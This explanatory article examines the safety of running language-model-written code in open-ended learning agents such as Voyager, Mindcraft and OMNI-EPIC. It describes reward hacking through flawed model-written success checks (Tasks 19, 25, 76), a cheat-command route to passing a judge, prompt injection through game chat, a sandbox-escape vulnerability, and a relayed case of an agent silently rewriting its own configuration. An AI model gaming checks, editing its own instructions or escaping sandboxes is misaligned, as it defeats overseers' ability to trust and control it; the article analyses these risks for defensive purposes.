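# Running skills and training environments written by language models in open-ended learning agents

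## Agents that write the code they learn from

An open-ended learning agent keeps generating new tasks or goals for itself and learning from them, with no fixed final task. Since 2023, several research groups have built such agents around large language models. In some of them, the model writes code that the surrounding software runs automatically, sometimes for thousands of rounds. The code may control the agent, set up the environment it practises in, or replace parts of the agent itself. The risk depends on which machine runs the code, what the code can access from there, and whether a person or program checks it first.

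*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) formally defines open-endedness using an observer who watches the sequence of artifacts a system produces and tries to predict later ones. The observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts is ℓ(t, T). The system is novel if, for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with a larger expected error: E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. It is learnable if seeing more artifacts always lowers the expected error: E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T. An open-ended system is both novel and learnable. A television showing random static soon stops being novel, because the observer learns the distribution and then has nothing left to learn. A television that keeps jumping to unrelated channels is not learnable, because earlier channels don't help the observer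 predict the next one.

### Why code

Older open-ended systems drew their tasks from a space their designers had defined in advance, and they tended to exhaust it. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AdA, an agent trained in a 3D world with 25 billion task variants. Its novelty began to level off after about a month of training, and they attribute this to the limited richness of the task space and the size of the agent's network.

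Having the model write code is an obvious way to remove the limit on what tasks it can create. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024) point out in *OMNI-EPIC* that Python is Turing-complete, meaning that it can express any computation a computer can perform, so a model that writes Python could in principle create any computable environment. Their own system writes only for one physics simulator, PyBullet, but they want later versions to download, install and modify simulators, or write new ones. This generality also makes the code a risk to the machine that runs it, because it could do things like delete files, which a system that only picks obstacle sizes from a menu cannot do.

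Programs also combine well. In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) had a language model play the video game Minecraft by writing programs instead of choosing single movements, because one program can cover a long stretch of behaviour and call other programs. *ODYSSEY*, by Liu, Li and colleagues, describes a later Minecraft agent whose library has 40 primitive skills and 183 skills built from them. If the agent calls the skill for mining a diamond and has no iron pickaxe, that skill calls the one for crafting a pickaxe. Hugging Face's guide for agent developers, *Secure code execution*, argues that code combines better than the usual alternative, a structured form in which the model names a tool and its inputs, because such forms cannot be nested or defined once and reused like functions.

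Finally, people can read code. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents built around code, describes code as executable, inspectable and stateful. A stored program is easier to examine than the weights of a neural network, though people may not actually examine it.

### Four things a model may write

A skill is a stored program that makes the agent carry out one kind of task and that later programs can call. For example, Voyager has a function for crafting a stone shovel. It keeps such functions in a growing skill library and retrieves them from there.

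A task is a problem to practise on, and it can be written as an English sentence or as a program. In a system called Absolute Zero, the model writes tasks as programs, such as a short function whose output it must then work out.

Environment code defines a simulated world, its reward, its end conditions and often its test of success. For the task of crossing a bridge with moving segments, OMNI-EPIC's model writes a `reset` function that puts the robot at the start, a `step` function that moves the segments, a `reward` function that gives reward for progress and a `terminated` function that checks whether the robot has fallen.

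The model may also rewrite the agent's own program. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent edit its own Python source. For example, the agent changed its file-editing tool, which could only replace whole files, so that it could replace a chosen string.

Environments, tasks and agent versions usually go into an archive, a growing store from which the system derives new ones.

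These kinds of code differ in how much of the machine's resources they need for ordinary work. A Minecraft skill needs the game's control functions. Environment code needs a simulator and a lot of processor time. A self-editing agent needs to read and write files and run commands, so Zhang and colleagues gave theirs a command shell from the start.

### The common loop

The systems differ in detail, but most of them go through the same steps.

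1. Propose. A model chooses the next task, with past successes and failures in its prompt.
2. Write. A model turns the task into code, usually with a few related items from the library or archive as examples.
3. Run. The system executes the new program. Unreviewed code runs here for the first time.
4. Feed errors back. Error messages and observations go into the prompt, the model revises the program, and the system runs it again. Each retry is another unreviewed program. Voyager allows four rounds before it moves to a different task, and OMNI-EPIC allows five attempts at repairing code that fails to compile.
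5. Judge. A scorer, which is the code or model that decides whether the agent solved the task or how much reward it gets, assesses the result. In OMNI-EPIC the model writes the success check too, so unreviewed code also runs at this step.
6. Store. The program enters the library or archive. Nothing need run at this point, but it is the last chance to stop a bad program before other programs depend on it.
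7. Reuse. Later programs call the stored code, or start from altered copies of it. It runs again, in situations that nobody tested.

A self-editing agent adds another exposure at the writing step, because the agent writing the next version is already running code generated in earlier rounds.

The loop could hardly work without running code before judging it, because its information comes from execution. There is also a theoretical reason to run code first. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) recalls the well-known result that for many programs, no one can predict the outcome without running them. A reviewer can still answer narrower questions beforehand, such as which files a program opens, but review alone will not establish what the program does.

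The judging step is a poor substitute for such a review. Voyager's judge is a second instance of the language model, which receives the agent's current state and the task and reports whether the agent has achieved it. A program that crafted the shovel and also erased a directory on the computer would leave the same shovel in the inventory, so the judge would miss the deletion. OMNI-EPIC has a model examine each new task and its code before training begins, but only to assess whether the task is interestingly different from earlier ones.

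### The simulated world and the host

The erased directory in that example is on the host, not in Minecraft. The host is the real computer that runs the generated code, with its files, network and credentials. The simulated world is what the simulator computes, such as a landscape with a character in it or a bridge with a robot on it. A Voyager skill makes the character mine or craft, but it is a JavaScript program that an interpreter on the host executes. OMNI-EPIC's reward function is an ordinary Python function, so it can open files and network connections unless something prevents it.

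Code that does no harm in the simulated world can still harm the host. For example, a model might write a reward function that correctly measures the robot's progress across the bridge but also saves a picture of the scene at every step, perhaps for debugging. The robot would learn to cross and the scorer would report success, but after some millions of steps the pictures would fill the disk. Hugging Face describes nearly the same case, in which a model saves thousands of images using Pillow, a harmless Python image-processing library that the user had allowed. Conversely, a skill that burns down a Minecraft village may leave the host unharmed.

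Code written by an open-ended learning agent runs on a real machine from the first round, however simple the world it describes. Writing on the safety of open-ended learning often places the danger elsewhere. Hughes and colleagues note that current systems operate in narrow simulated environments, and they expect the dangers to matter more as agents train in broader simulations or keep learning in the real world. That seems right about the agent's behaviour, but not about the code it writes.

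What stands between the code and the host, if anything does, is a sandbox: a restricted place to run code, which limits what the code can read, write, contact and consume. Restricted interpreters, containers and virtual machines all serve the purpose, with quite different strength. (Players also call Minecraft a sandbox game. They mean that it sets them no goals, and the phrase has nothing to do with protecting a computer.)

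### Where harm comes from, and what form it takes

Model-written code most often does harm through simple mistakes, such as a wrong path in a program meant to clear a temporary folder, or a loop that never ends. Hugging Face's *smolagents documentation*, which covers a library for agents that act by writing code, calls this risk low but mentions cases in which a model tried to run potentially dangerous code.

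Pressure to score is a less familiar source, and it matters more in a learning system than elsewhere because a system that keeps whatever scores well also keeps programs that score well in ways the designers did not intend. Reward hacking is the usual name for raising a measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure. It is much older than language models. Lehman and colleagues collected 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures by copying, random variation and selection. In some, the evolved solutions met a badly chosen scoring rule without doing what the researchers wanted. In others, they exploited bugs that nobody knew the simulator had. The editors picked these stories from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, so they are little evidence of how often such things happen. They do show that reward hacking requires neither intent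 nor an understanding of the simulator. Zhang and colleagues worry that changes self-editing agents make only to raise a benchmark score could accidentally introduce security weaknesses, though they report no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents their system produced.

The remaining source of risk is hostile text. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page, and those instructions alter the code it writes. An agent that reads only its own archive has little exposure to this, but the exposure grows once outsiders can write into what it reads. Hughes and colleagues suggest the internet as a rich supply of training tasks. Hugging Face also lists tampering with the model as a risk, but rates it as extremely unlikely for well-known models on secure infrastructure. Tampering belongs with hostile text because an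 outsider shapes the code in both cases. Hugging Face does not list pressure to score as a risk, presumably because an ordinary code-writing agent does not keep and build on its best-scoring programs.

The consequences also fall into three kinds:

- Damage inside the sandbox. The code spoils something it had legitimate access to, such as the archive, the scorer or itself. Zhang and colleagues provide for a mild version, in which an agent edits itself so badly that it can no longer edit code, and the system discards it.
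- Use of resources that the operator did not grant. These may be disk space, memory, processor time, network connections or paid services.
- Escalation to wider access. The code gets past the sandbox's limits and reaches the host's files, its credentials or other machines. OSV's *CVE-2025-9959* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, records a flaw through which code written under prompt injection could escape the restricted Python interpreter in smolagents.

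Any of the sources can lead to any of the consequences. An endless loop uses the same processor time whether it is a mistake or a trick that happened to raise the score. A cap on processor time stops the loop in either case, but a reviewer who looks only for malice will probably approve it.

### How this differs from a coding assistant

Programmers run model-written code every day through coding assistants, and many of the same precautions apply there. Open-ended learning agents differ partly in the volume of code involved. A Voyager experiment runs for 160 rounds of prompting. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine produces 80 new agents, over about two weeks on the larger of its two benchmarks, and each agent then writes code for at least ten test problems. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) cites FunSearch, a system that evolves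 programs, as needing roughly a million iterations to find one useful rule for packing items into bins.

At such volumes, no person reads every program. Sheth and colleagues consider direct oversight of every artifact often impractical, and suggest lightweight automatic monitors that escalate doubtful cases. Reading an early sample may be a poor guide to later programs. Sheth and colleagues define a failure of certification as a case where a reviewer, using only what she knows at a given time, expects an earlier artifact to cause an acceptable level of harm but a later one to exceed that level. The definition doesn't prove that such failures will occur, but the novelty condition makes them a reasonable concern, because a system designed to meet it keeps producing programs that a reviewer with fixed knowledge predicts less and less well.

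The other difference from a coding assistant is that the agent stores and reuses its code. An assistant's faulty patch stays in one code base, where a developer may find it, but an agent's faulty skill can be called by other skills. If the pickaxe skill has a flaw, the flaw runs whenever the diamond skill needs a pickaxe. Retrieved skills also go into the model's prompt as examples, so the model can copy a bad pattern from an old skill into new programs that never call it.

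The line between open-ended learning agents and other agents is not sharp. Some assistants and personal agents now keep memories and skills between sessions and act without step-by-step approval. Sheth and colleagues relay a report about OpenClaw, a personal agent that scheduled a nightly job to add new instructions to its own configuration file. Its behaviour drifted, and nobody noticed for two weeks. This is a single second-hand anecdote, and OpenClaw was not designed as an open-ended learner. But like those learners, it wrote and stored instructions automatically, without anyone reading them, and those instructions shaped what it did next.

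## Voyager and Mindcraft: skills written as JavaScript

Voyager was one of the first agents to store programs written by a language model and reuse them in new programs. Wang and colleagues released it in May 2023 and published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024. They gave the agent only a very general goal, to "discover as many diverse things as possible", and let it find its own tasks.

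### From a proposed task to a stored program

GPT-4, OpenAI's newest language model at the time, proposes each task. Its prompt describes the character's inventory, equipment, surroundings, health, hunger and position, and lists the tasks the agent has completed or failed. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, generates questions and answers about the game as background. The prompt also includes an instruction to avoid tasks that are still too hard, so a character in a desert should collect sand and cactus before looking for iron. GPT-4 sometimes proposes impossible tasks anyway, such as making a copper sword, which didn't exist in the game.

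A second call to GPT-4 turns the task into a JavaScript function that controls the character through Mineflayer, a JavaScript library for Minecraft bots. Voyager adds ready-made functions, called control primitives, on top of Mineflayer. A developer's notes, *minecraft gameplay and voyager seed skills* (2026), describe several of them. `mineBlock` finds a block of the right type within a distance of 32, walks to it and collects it. `exploreUntil` moves the character in one direction until a check succeeds or time runs out. The prompt contains these primitives, some skills from the library, and instructions to reason before writing code and to keep the function generic, because later functions will reuse it.

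Voyager runs the function immediately. If a primitive fails, it posts the reason in the game's chat, such as the character needing two more planks to make sticks. If the program itself is faulty, the JavaScript interpreter returns an error. In one example from Wang and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote a function to craft an acacia axe, received an error message saying that no such item exists, and rewrote the function to craft a wooden axe.

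The judge, a separate GPT-4 call that receives the game state and the task but not the program, then checks the result. Wang and colleagues call this step self-verification. If the judge approves, Voyager stores the function in the skill library without any further check. If not, the judge suggests how to complete the task, and Voyager adds the suggestion to the next prompt with the old code and the error messages. Voyager drops a task after four failed rounds but may retry it later.

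GPT-3.5 writes a short description of each stored skill, and an embedding model turns the description into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a new task arrives, GPT-3.5 drafts a general suggestion for solving it. Voyager combines the suggestion with feedback from the game, turns this text into a vector too, and retrieves the five skills whose descriptions match it best. The search therefore depends on what a skill is for, and takes side effects into account only if the description mentions them.

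GPT-4 receives the source code of the retrieved skills and can call them by name. For example, Wang and colleagues' function `mineCobblestone` calls `craftWoodenPickaxe` if the character has no pickaxe. The prompt asks for reusable skills, but some in the library are less reusable, such as `mineThreeMoreOakLogs` and `obtainOneMoreAcaciaLog`, which look like records of single tasks.

### What the skill library achieved

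Within 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the agents Wang and colleagues compared it with. On average it made its first wooden tool after 6 rounds and its first iron tool after 21. AutoGPT, a program that splits a goal into smaller goals, needed 92 and 135 rounds. Two other methods, ReAct and Reflexion, made no tools. Only Voyager made a diamond tool, in one of three runs.

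These comparisons probably overstate Voyager's advantage somewhat. The other methods were designed for text tasks, and Wang and colleagues had to adapt them to Minecraft themselves. Each method was also run only three times. The version of Voyager without a skill library is a more informative comparison, because it differs in only one part. It was about as fast as the full system at first, and made a stone tool slightly sooner (9 rounds against 11). But it never made a diamond tool, and its discoveries levelled off later in the run.

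The library helped more clearly when Wang and colleagues moved the character to a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four tasks it had not seen. The table gives the average number of rounds and, in brackets, how many of three attempts succeeded within 50 rounds.

| Task | Voyager | Voyager without its library | AutoGPT with Voyager's library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 (3) | 36 (2) | 39 (1) |
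| Golden sword | 18 (3) | 30 (3) | 30 (1) |
| Lava bucket | 21 (3) | 27 (3) | none (0) |
| Compass | 18 (3) | 26 (3) | 30 (2) |

AutoGPT solved none of the tasks on its own but benefited from programs that another agent had written. This helps explain why people would want to keep and share skill libraries. Sharing a skill can also pass its flaws to agents that did not write it.

Wang and colleagues also removed other parts of Voyager one at a time. The number of items it discovered fell by 93% when they replaced GPT-4's choice of tasks with a random one, and by 73% when they removed self-verification. Without self-verification, Voyager has no good way to decide when to retry a task and when to move on.

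The 73% figure shows that the judge is useful, but it doesn't measure how often the judge is right. Wang and colleagues mention one kind of mistake, in which the judge failed to recognise spider string in the inventory as evidence that the character had beaten a spider. Such a mistake wastes a few rounds, but wrongly approving a program is worse because it puts a faulty program in the library.

### Where the JavaScript runs

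A Voyager experiment runs three programs on the user's computer: a Python program that calls the language models, a Node.js process that runs the JavaScript outside a web browser, and Minecraft itself. *Project structure of: MineDojo/Voyager*, an outline of the repository's files, lists a Python file that connects the Python program to the game and another that monitors subprocesses.

The Node.js process is a small local web server that also controls the Minecraft character. In each round, the Python program sends it the new code and the stored skills that the code may call, all as text. The server joins the two texts, wraps them in a function and passes the result to `eval`, a built-in JavaScript function that runs text as code. Because the new program and the stored skills are in the same text, they can call one another by name.

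`eval` does not isolate the code. When a script calls it in this way, the new code can use every variable visible at that point in the script. Voyager's server script begins by loading Node's file-system module as `fs`, so a generated skill can delete a file by calling `fs.unlinkSync`, without importing anything. It can also load other Node modules to open network connections or start other programs. The skill runs with the permissions of the person who started Voyager.

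Those permissions are usually broad. In the repository's README, Wang and colleagues explain how to install Voyager directly on Ubuntu, Windows or macOS. The README has no step for setting up a container or virtual machine, and no warning about running generated code. Its example script has the user enter an OpenAI key in plain text. Generated skills don't need the key, but they could read it from the script if the user saves the file in the usual way.

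Voyager's recovery measures protect the experiment inside the game, but none of them restricts which files a skill can open. If the character stays stuck too long, the server teleports it. Before a fresh start, the server can kill the character so that it reappears, and empty its inventory. If a skill throws an error, the server catches it and reports the faulty line to GPT-4.

*Voyager Local Implementation Insights* (2026), a planning note for a small project with Minecraft characters, rejects this design. It calls Voyager's use of `eval` on generated JavaScript "completely unacceptable" for the project. The plan keeps Voyager's text descriptions of the game and still tells the model why an action failed, but the model can only choose from five hand-written tools, for observing, moving, speaking, waiting and remembering. This removes the risk of running generated code, but it also prevents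 the model from writing new skills. That restriction is reasonable for a character that mostly talks to other characters, though it would defeat the purpose of Voyager.

Cloudflare's *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster* similarly advises against passing model-written code straight to `eval`, because a malicious user could prompt the model to insert a vulnerability. Cloudflare has a commercial interest in this advice, since it sells a service for running such code safely, but the technical point is correct.

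ADAM, a later Minecraft agent, also reuses Voyager's method of running code. The code that YuShu published for ADAM imports Voyager's connection to the game and its subprocess monitor. To learn what an action does, however, ADAM runs a script from a folder of prepared actions and asks the model which items the action needs and which it produces. The model returns its answer in a fixed format and writes no JavaScript at this step. Running code through this connection is much less dangerous when the code comes from a fixed set that a person could read in an afternoon.

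### Is Minecraft "safe and harmless"?

In their broader impact statement, Wang and colleagues describe Minecraft as a "safe and harmless 3D video game environment". They add that using Voyager with physical robots would require people to add safety constraints.

This is a fair description of the simulated world. Following the README, the user creates a single-player world and opens it to the local network so that the bot can join. The character may die or ruin the landscape, but that hurts nobody. Strangers on the internet also can't easily type instructions that the model might follow.

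GPT-4 was probably also unlikely to damage the host by accident. The prompts are about Minecraft, and the primitives cover most of what a skill has to do, so GPT-4 had little reason to write code that accesses the disk. The limitations that Wang and colleagues discuss are the price of GPT-4, skills that fail, and items or functions that GPT-4 invents, none of which involves damage to a computer.

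But the statement leaves out the host computer, where generated code can reach a person's files before anyone connects the agent to a robot. A low chance of an accident with GPT-4 in 2023 is also weak evidence that the arrangement is safe, because that chance depends on the code the model writes, and people have since used the same design with other models and tasks.

Shared skill libraries weaken the statement further. The README explains how to load a library from an earlier run, and the repository includes a guide to contributing and sharing libraries. A downloaded library contains programs that someone else's model wrote, or that someone may have edited since. Voyager gives these programs the same access as its own, so playing in a private world doesn't protect a user from dangerous text in the library.

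### A harmless skill that the judge should not have passed

Suppose the task is to mine three oak logs, and GPT-4 writes the following function. (The example is invented, but it uses only what Voyager's server makes available.)

```js
async function mineThreeOakLogs(bot) {
  setInterval(() => {
    fs.appendFileSync("progress.log", bot.entity.position + "\n");
  }, 100);
  await mineBlock(bot, "oak_log", 3);
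  bot.chat("Three oak logs mined.");
}
```

The function starts a timer that writes the character's position to a file on the host every tenth of a second. A programmer might add such a timer to find out why a character keeps getting stuck. The function then mines the logs and finishes without stopping the timer, which keeps writing until the Node.js process ends.

The task requires three oak logs and the inventory contains three, so the judge approves the skill, which is the right decision given the information it has. GPT-3.5 describes the skill as one that mines oak logs, and Voyager stores it.

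Some rounds later, the agent needs wood for a crafting table. Voyager retrieves the skill, and GPT-4 writes a new function that calls it. Each call starts another timer. If this happens ten times before the Node.js process restarts, ten timers will together write 100 lines a second. GPT-4 may also treat the timer as good practice and copy it into a skill for mining stone.

The damage here is trivial. At 30 bytes a line, a single timer writes about 26 megabytes a day. Restarting the process stops the timer, but the file remains, and the next call to the skill starts the writing again. A similar timer that sent a request to somebody's website every tenth of a second would be more of a nuisance.

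A more obvious runaway loop would be less likely to get into the library. If the function contained `while (true) {}`, the Node.js process would never leave the loop to report the state of the game. The Python program would wait until its time limit expired, and the judge would have nothing to approve. Voyager is therefore better at rejecting programs that visibly fail than programs that finish their task but leave something running.

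Replacing the judge wouldn't solve this problem by itself. *Voyager Local Implementation Insights* recommends fixed checks in place of a language model, which would avoid mistakes like the one about the spider string, but a fixed check that counts the logs would still approve the skill. A person might approve it too. Wang and colleagues had people judge building tasks, such as a house, because Voyager couldn't see the result, and someone checking in the game whether the house looks right has no reason to look for a log file. Any of these judges would have to look at the host or read the code to notice the timer.

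Judging success only from the game's state also leaves room for reward hacking. The README tells users to allow cheats, and Voyager's server uses chat commands such as `/give` to return items to the character. Generated skills can write in the same chat, and the server script does not filter out commands. A skill could therefore use `/give` to give the character a diamond, and the judge would find it in the inventory. The library would then list the skill as a way to mine diamonds, although it would work only where the game allows cheats.

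### Mindcraft's switch, sandbox and warnings

Mindcraft is a later open-source framework for running Minecraft characters with language models. It also uses Mineflayer and can let the model write and run code on the user's computer. A February 2025 version of its README opens with a warning about this risk.

Mindcraft's main safeguard is that it does not let the model write code by default. To allow it, the user has to set `allow_insecure_coding` to true in a settings file, and the option's name makes the risk hard to miss. Voyager has no comparable switch, and could hardly have one that was off by default, because an agent that learns by writing skills does nothing useful without writing code. Mindcraft's default therefore protects people who want a character to play or talk with, but does little for someone who wants an open-ended learning agent.

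Mindcraft's developers warn that generated code, which runs in a sandbox once the user enables code writing, is still vulnerable to injection attacks. They tell users not to connect the bot to public servers while code writing is on. They don't specify in the warning what the sandbox blocks, and they give no test results.

This last rule guards against prompt injection. On a public server, anyone with a Minecraft account could ask the bot through the game's chat to run some JavaScript, and the model's code would then run on the computer of whoever started the bot. Whether the attack does any harm depends on the sandbox.

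Staying off public servers removes most of this danger but doesn't prevent mistakes. The model could write the skill with the forgotten timer just as easily in a private world. The effect would depend on the sandbox. If the sandbox blocks access to the file system, the skill gets an error when it tries to write the log, and that error can go back to the model like any other. If the sandbox allows timers and doesn't limit processor time, a similar skill could still leave another calculation running.

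In the 2025 version, the developers also "strongly recommend" additional protection such as Docker, which runs software in containers. A container would keep the log file away from the user's own files, unless the user had given the container access to them. Users have to set this up themselves. The warning in a January 2026 copy of Mindcraft's README no longer includes the recommendation. It still describes the code as sandboxed but vulnerable, and no longer limits the vulnerability to public servers.

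Mindcraft's arrangement is clearly safer than Voyager's. By default it runs no generated code, and users who enable code writing get at least a sandbox and a plain description of the danger. It is harder to judge how much safer those users are, because that depends on whether they add a container and on how well the sandbox works, and the developers themselves call the option insecure.

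## OMNI-EPIC: training environments written as Python

In OMNI-EPIC, a language model writes the code for the training environments, whereas Voyager's model writes programs for a character in an existing game. Faldor and colleagues presented the system at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. A separate neural network, which writes no code, learns to control a simulated robot in these environments.

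### The loop, step by step

The archive starts with three tasks that Faldor and colleagues described in English: crossing a multicoloured bridge with gaps, climbing a staircase and kicking a ball into a goal. Each entry contains a description and the Python code for its environment. The system also keeps tasks that the robot failed to learn, to give the model examples of what is still too hard.

To find a new task, the system picks an entry at random and retrieves the most similar ones, up to five the robot has learned and up to five it has failed. Like Voyager, it measures similarity with vectors, but its vectors cover the code as well as the description. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from early 2024, receives these examples and describes a new task that should be neither too easy nor too hard for the robot.

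Claude 3 Opus then writes the environment as a Python class, a bundle of functions that share data. The class contains the reset, step, reward and termination functions from the bridge example, and a separate success check. For a task like running forward, the success check might only test whether the robot has passed a certain point. The reward function would give points for speed at every step, so that the robot can learn before it first reaches that point.

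Next, the system runs the new class. If the code raises an error, the model receives the code and the error message and writes a corrected version. If the code still fails after five rounds, the system discards it and generates a different task.

Once the code works, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, compares the task with the ten most similar ones in the archive and labels it interesting or uninteresting. The system discards uninteresting tasks and trains a robot on the others. The robot, modelled on R2D2 from *Star Wars*, can move forward or backward, turn either way, jump or do nothing. The reinforcement-learning algorithm DreamerV3 trains it by trial and error for two million steps in PyBullet, which takes about an hour on two graphics cards and 32 processor cores. For each new task, training starts from the network that learned the most similar earlier task, so skills can carry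 over.

Finally, the system runs the success check. If the robot passes, the task enters the archive as learned. If not, GPT-4o revises the environment, for instance by making the reward more helpful, and the robot tries again. The published settings allow one revision. If the robot still fails, the task enters the archive as failed.

### What runs during repair

OMNI-EPIC runs the generated code to find errors, rather than only checking its grammar, because the prompt for the repair step says the faulty code "returns an error when executed". Faldor and colleagues call these "compilation errors" and don't specify which functions the system calls at this point. Even loading a Python file runs every statement outside its functions, and creating the environment runs its `__init__` function, which can contain any code.

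Faldor and colleagues do not say whether this step is isolated. They describe the loop, the prompts and the computers they used without mentioning a container, restricted interpreter or other sandbox. Their code is public, so anyone who runs it can put the whole system in a sandbox. Without one, the generated class would have the permissions of the person who started the program, as a Voyager skill does.

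The prompts for writing and repairing code include an instruction to leave the import statements unchanged. The printed classes import only NumPy, a library for numerical work, and a ready-made class for the robot. The instruction probably keeps most generated code close to its purpose, but it doesn't block other code. Python's built-in `open` function can write a file without an import, NumPy can save arrays to disk, and PyBullet can save a simulation's state.

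The published tasks also show directly that the model does not always follow the prompts. In the prompt for proposing tasks, Faldor and colleagues tell the model that the robot cannot grab, pick up or carry objects, and not to suggest tasks that need these skills. At least four of the tasks they print from their longest run need them anyway: clearing a building site, serving tables in a restaurant, fetching a ball across rough ground and sorting items from a conveyor belt.

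An ordinary mistake in the generated code could strain the host machine on the first run. One of the paper's example environments, which the model receives, contains a 10 m by 10 m lake of lava. Its surface has 20 height values per metre in each direction, or 40,000 in total. The paper also describes a ball-kicking task on a ground of 1,000 m by 1,000 m. If the model combined the two and wrote a lava lake as large as that ground, the lake would have 400 million height values, which would take up 3.2 gigabytes before PyBullet made its own copy. Someone reading the code wouldn't notice the problem without multiplying out the dimensions. On a small machine, it could crash the process or slow down everything else.

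The check for interest comes too late to prevent this. If GPT-4o rejects a task, the system discards the code without undoing anything the code has already done. GPT-4o may call a task interesting if it is novel, surprising, fun to watch, suitably difficult or useful to humans. It receives the new task's full code, so it could notice a line that writes to the disk, but the prompt doesn't tell it to look for such things.

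The only instruction about harm in the prompts applies when the model proposes a task in English, before it writes any code. The model should make sure that the designs "pose no harm to humans and align with human values and ethics". This may keep it from proposing a game about running people over, but it doesn't address memory use, and the prompts for writing and repairing code have no equivalent.

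The interest check could easily run earlier, since GPT-4o could judge the English description before any code exists. This would save some work on dull tasks but do little to protect the host, since the check rejected only 1 of 23 tasks in the training run that Faldor and colleagues present in detail. A safety check would need its own question and would have to come before the code is first executed.

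Other faults would go undetected during repair. In one printed environment, logs roll towards a robot on a bridge, with a 5% chance of a new log appearing at each step. Two million training steps would produce about 100,000 logs. The code deletes logs that have rolled past the start of the bridge, and deletes the rest whenever a new attempt begins. If the model had left out these lines, a brief test would have produced a log or two and no error, and the simulator would have become very slow only later, during training.

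### What the runs showed

Training takes so long that Faldor and colleagues skipped it in their longest runs and assumed that the robot learned every task. The run they illustrate has 200 iterations, not counting tasks whose code never worked. The seed tasks have no moving platforms or obstacles, but many later ones do. The model also generated a dodgeball arena and a restaurant whose guests come and go.

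Faldor and colleagues measured variety by placing the tasks on a two-dimensional grid according to their vectors and counting the occupied cells. Over three repetitions, OMNI-EPIC filled significantly more cells than either a version without the archive or one that didn't request interesting tasks. This is good evidence that the system keeps producing different descriptions and programs, but it doesn't show that a robot could learn the tasks, and the robot used here could not carry dishes.

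OMNI-EPIC also reports five shorter runs with real training. In the run it presents in detail, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed at 6, and GPT-4o rejected 1 as uninteresting. The tasks adapted to the robot's successes and failures. After the robot had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, the model generated a bridge with both, and the robot learned that too. When the robot failed to push a box on a moving platform, later platform tasks left out the pushing.

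Robots also learned more when they started from a previously trained network. On 25 tasks, repeated five times, they learned a median of 63.2%, against 36.8% for robots that started from scratch. The confidence intervals overlap (42.1 to 69.5 and 31.6 to 53.7), so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Removing the failed tasks from the model's prompt reduced the number of learned tasks to 7, and removing every mention of suitable difficulty reduced it to zero.

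All these counts depend on the success checks that the model writes. To test the checks, Faldor and colleagues showed 50 people videos of the robot and the task descriptions, and asked whether the robot had succeeded. People and code agreed in 72.7% of cases. But if the videos came from the run with 16 successes and 6 failures, a participant who always answered "success" would also have agreed with the code on 72.7% of tasks (16 of 22). Without a breakdown of the disagreements, the figure doesn't show how well the checks distinguish success from failure, or how often they pass a robot that has failed.

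Faldor and colleagues tried using a vision-language model, which can interpret images, to judge success from pictures, but found the models available at the time too inaccurate. Current models would probably do better at this and at writing the checks.

### Task 76: a building site and its shortcuts

Faldor and colleagues print the whole environment for Task 76, one of the tasks from the long run. The robot has to clear a building site of five bricks, five metal scraps and five wooden planks. According to the description, it must pick up the pieces one at a time and put each in the bin for its material. It should avoid a bulldozer and an excavator, and return to its starting corner within ten minutes.

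The robot cannot pick anything up, so the code uses touch as a substitute. Simplified, the bookkeeping for each piece looks like this:

```python
if touching(robot, piece):
    picked[piece] = True       # 1 point, the first time only
if picked[piece] and touching(piece, correct_bin):
    placed[piece] = True       # 10 points, the first time only
```

The printed class doesn't limit the robot to one piece at a time. Once the robot touches a piece, the piece counts as picked up until the attempt ends, even if the robot moves away. The robot can therefore "pick up" all fifteen pieces in one tour of the site. The code builds the bins as solid blocks and counts a piece as placed when it touches the outside of the right block.

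The robot may not have to do all the pushing. In the code, the excavator is a sphere that travels in a circle, and its path passes through the metal bin. If the robot has touched a scrap and the sphere then pushes that scrap against the bin, the robot gets the 10 points.

The `reset` function also resets only the robot's position. Other printed environments move their boxes and dominoes back too, which suggests that the ready-made robot class does not reset objects automatically. If that is right, each new attempt at Task 76 starts with the debris where the last one left it. A brick already leaning against its bin would then earn the robot 11 points at the first touch.

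Nobody trained a robot on this task. A robot that learned to complete it would probably touch everything, push the pieces against the blocks, several at once where possible, and drive back to the corner. This is not what the description requires, though pushing is a sensible way for a robot without hands to clear a site. The prompt asks for rewards between −10 and 10, but the robot would earn 100 points at every step in the corner until time ran out, because success doesn't end the attempt.

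Even this may be too hard to learn. The pieces are all the same grey, the blocks are all the same darker grey, and the robot gets no reward for moving a piece closer to its bin. It might well learn only to touch the pieces, which earns an easy 15 points, and leave them where they are.

If a robot learned to plough, the success check would pass it. The archive would contain a learned task described as picking up and carrying one piece at a time. The model uses such entries to decide what the robot is ready for, so it might next propose carrying something fragile. The long run already shows a mild form of this problem, since the system treated every interesting task as learned.

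The code for Task 76 is harmless to the host. It uses only NumPy and PyBullet, opens no files and makes no network connections. Its faults all affect what the robot learns, so neither a sandbox nor a review limited to dangerous operations would catch them.

Similar faults appear in the run with real training. In Task 19, the robot should push a cube into a target zone, but the success check measures the robot's distance from the zone instead of the cube's, so the robot can pass by driving into the zone alone. In the nearly identical Task 18, the model wrote a check that measures the right distance. In Task 25, the robot should push a box against a wall, climb onto the box and jump on top of the wall. The check passes as soon as the robot touches any part of the wall, and each new touch earns 10 points, so a robot could drive around the box and bump into the wall repeatedly.

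Faldor and colleagues expect success checks to be less open to reward hacking than reward functions, because the robot doesn't train on them. This is reasonable if the two functions contain different mistakes, but the same model writes both at the same time. In Task 19, both contain the same mistake, so part of the reward leads the robot to the place where it passes the check.

### Darwin Completeness

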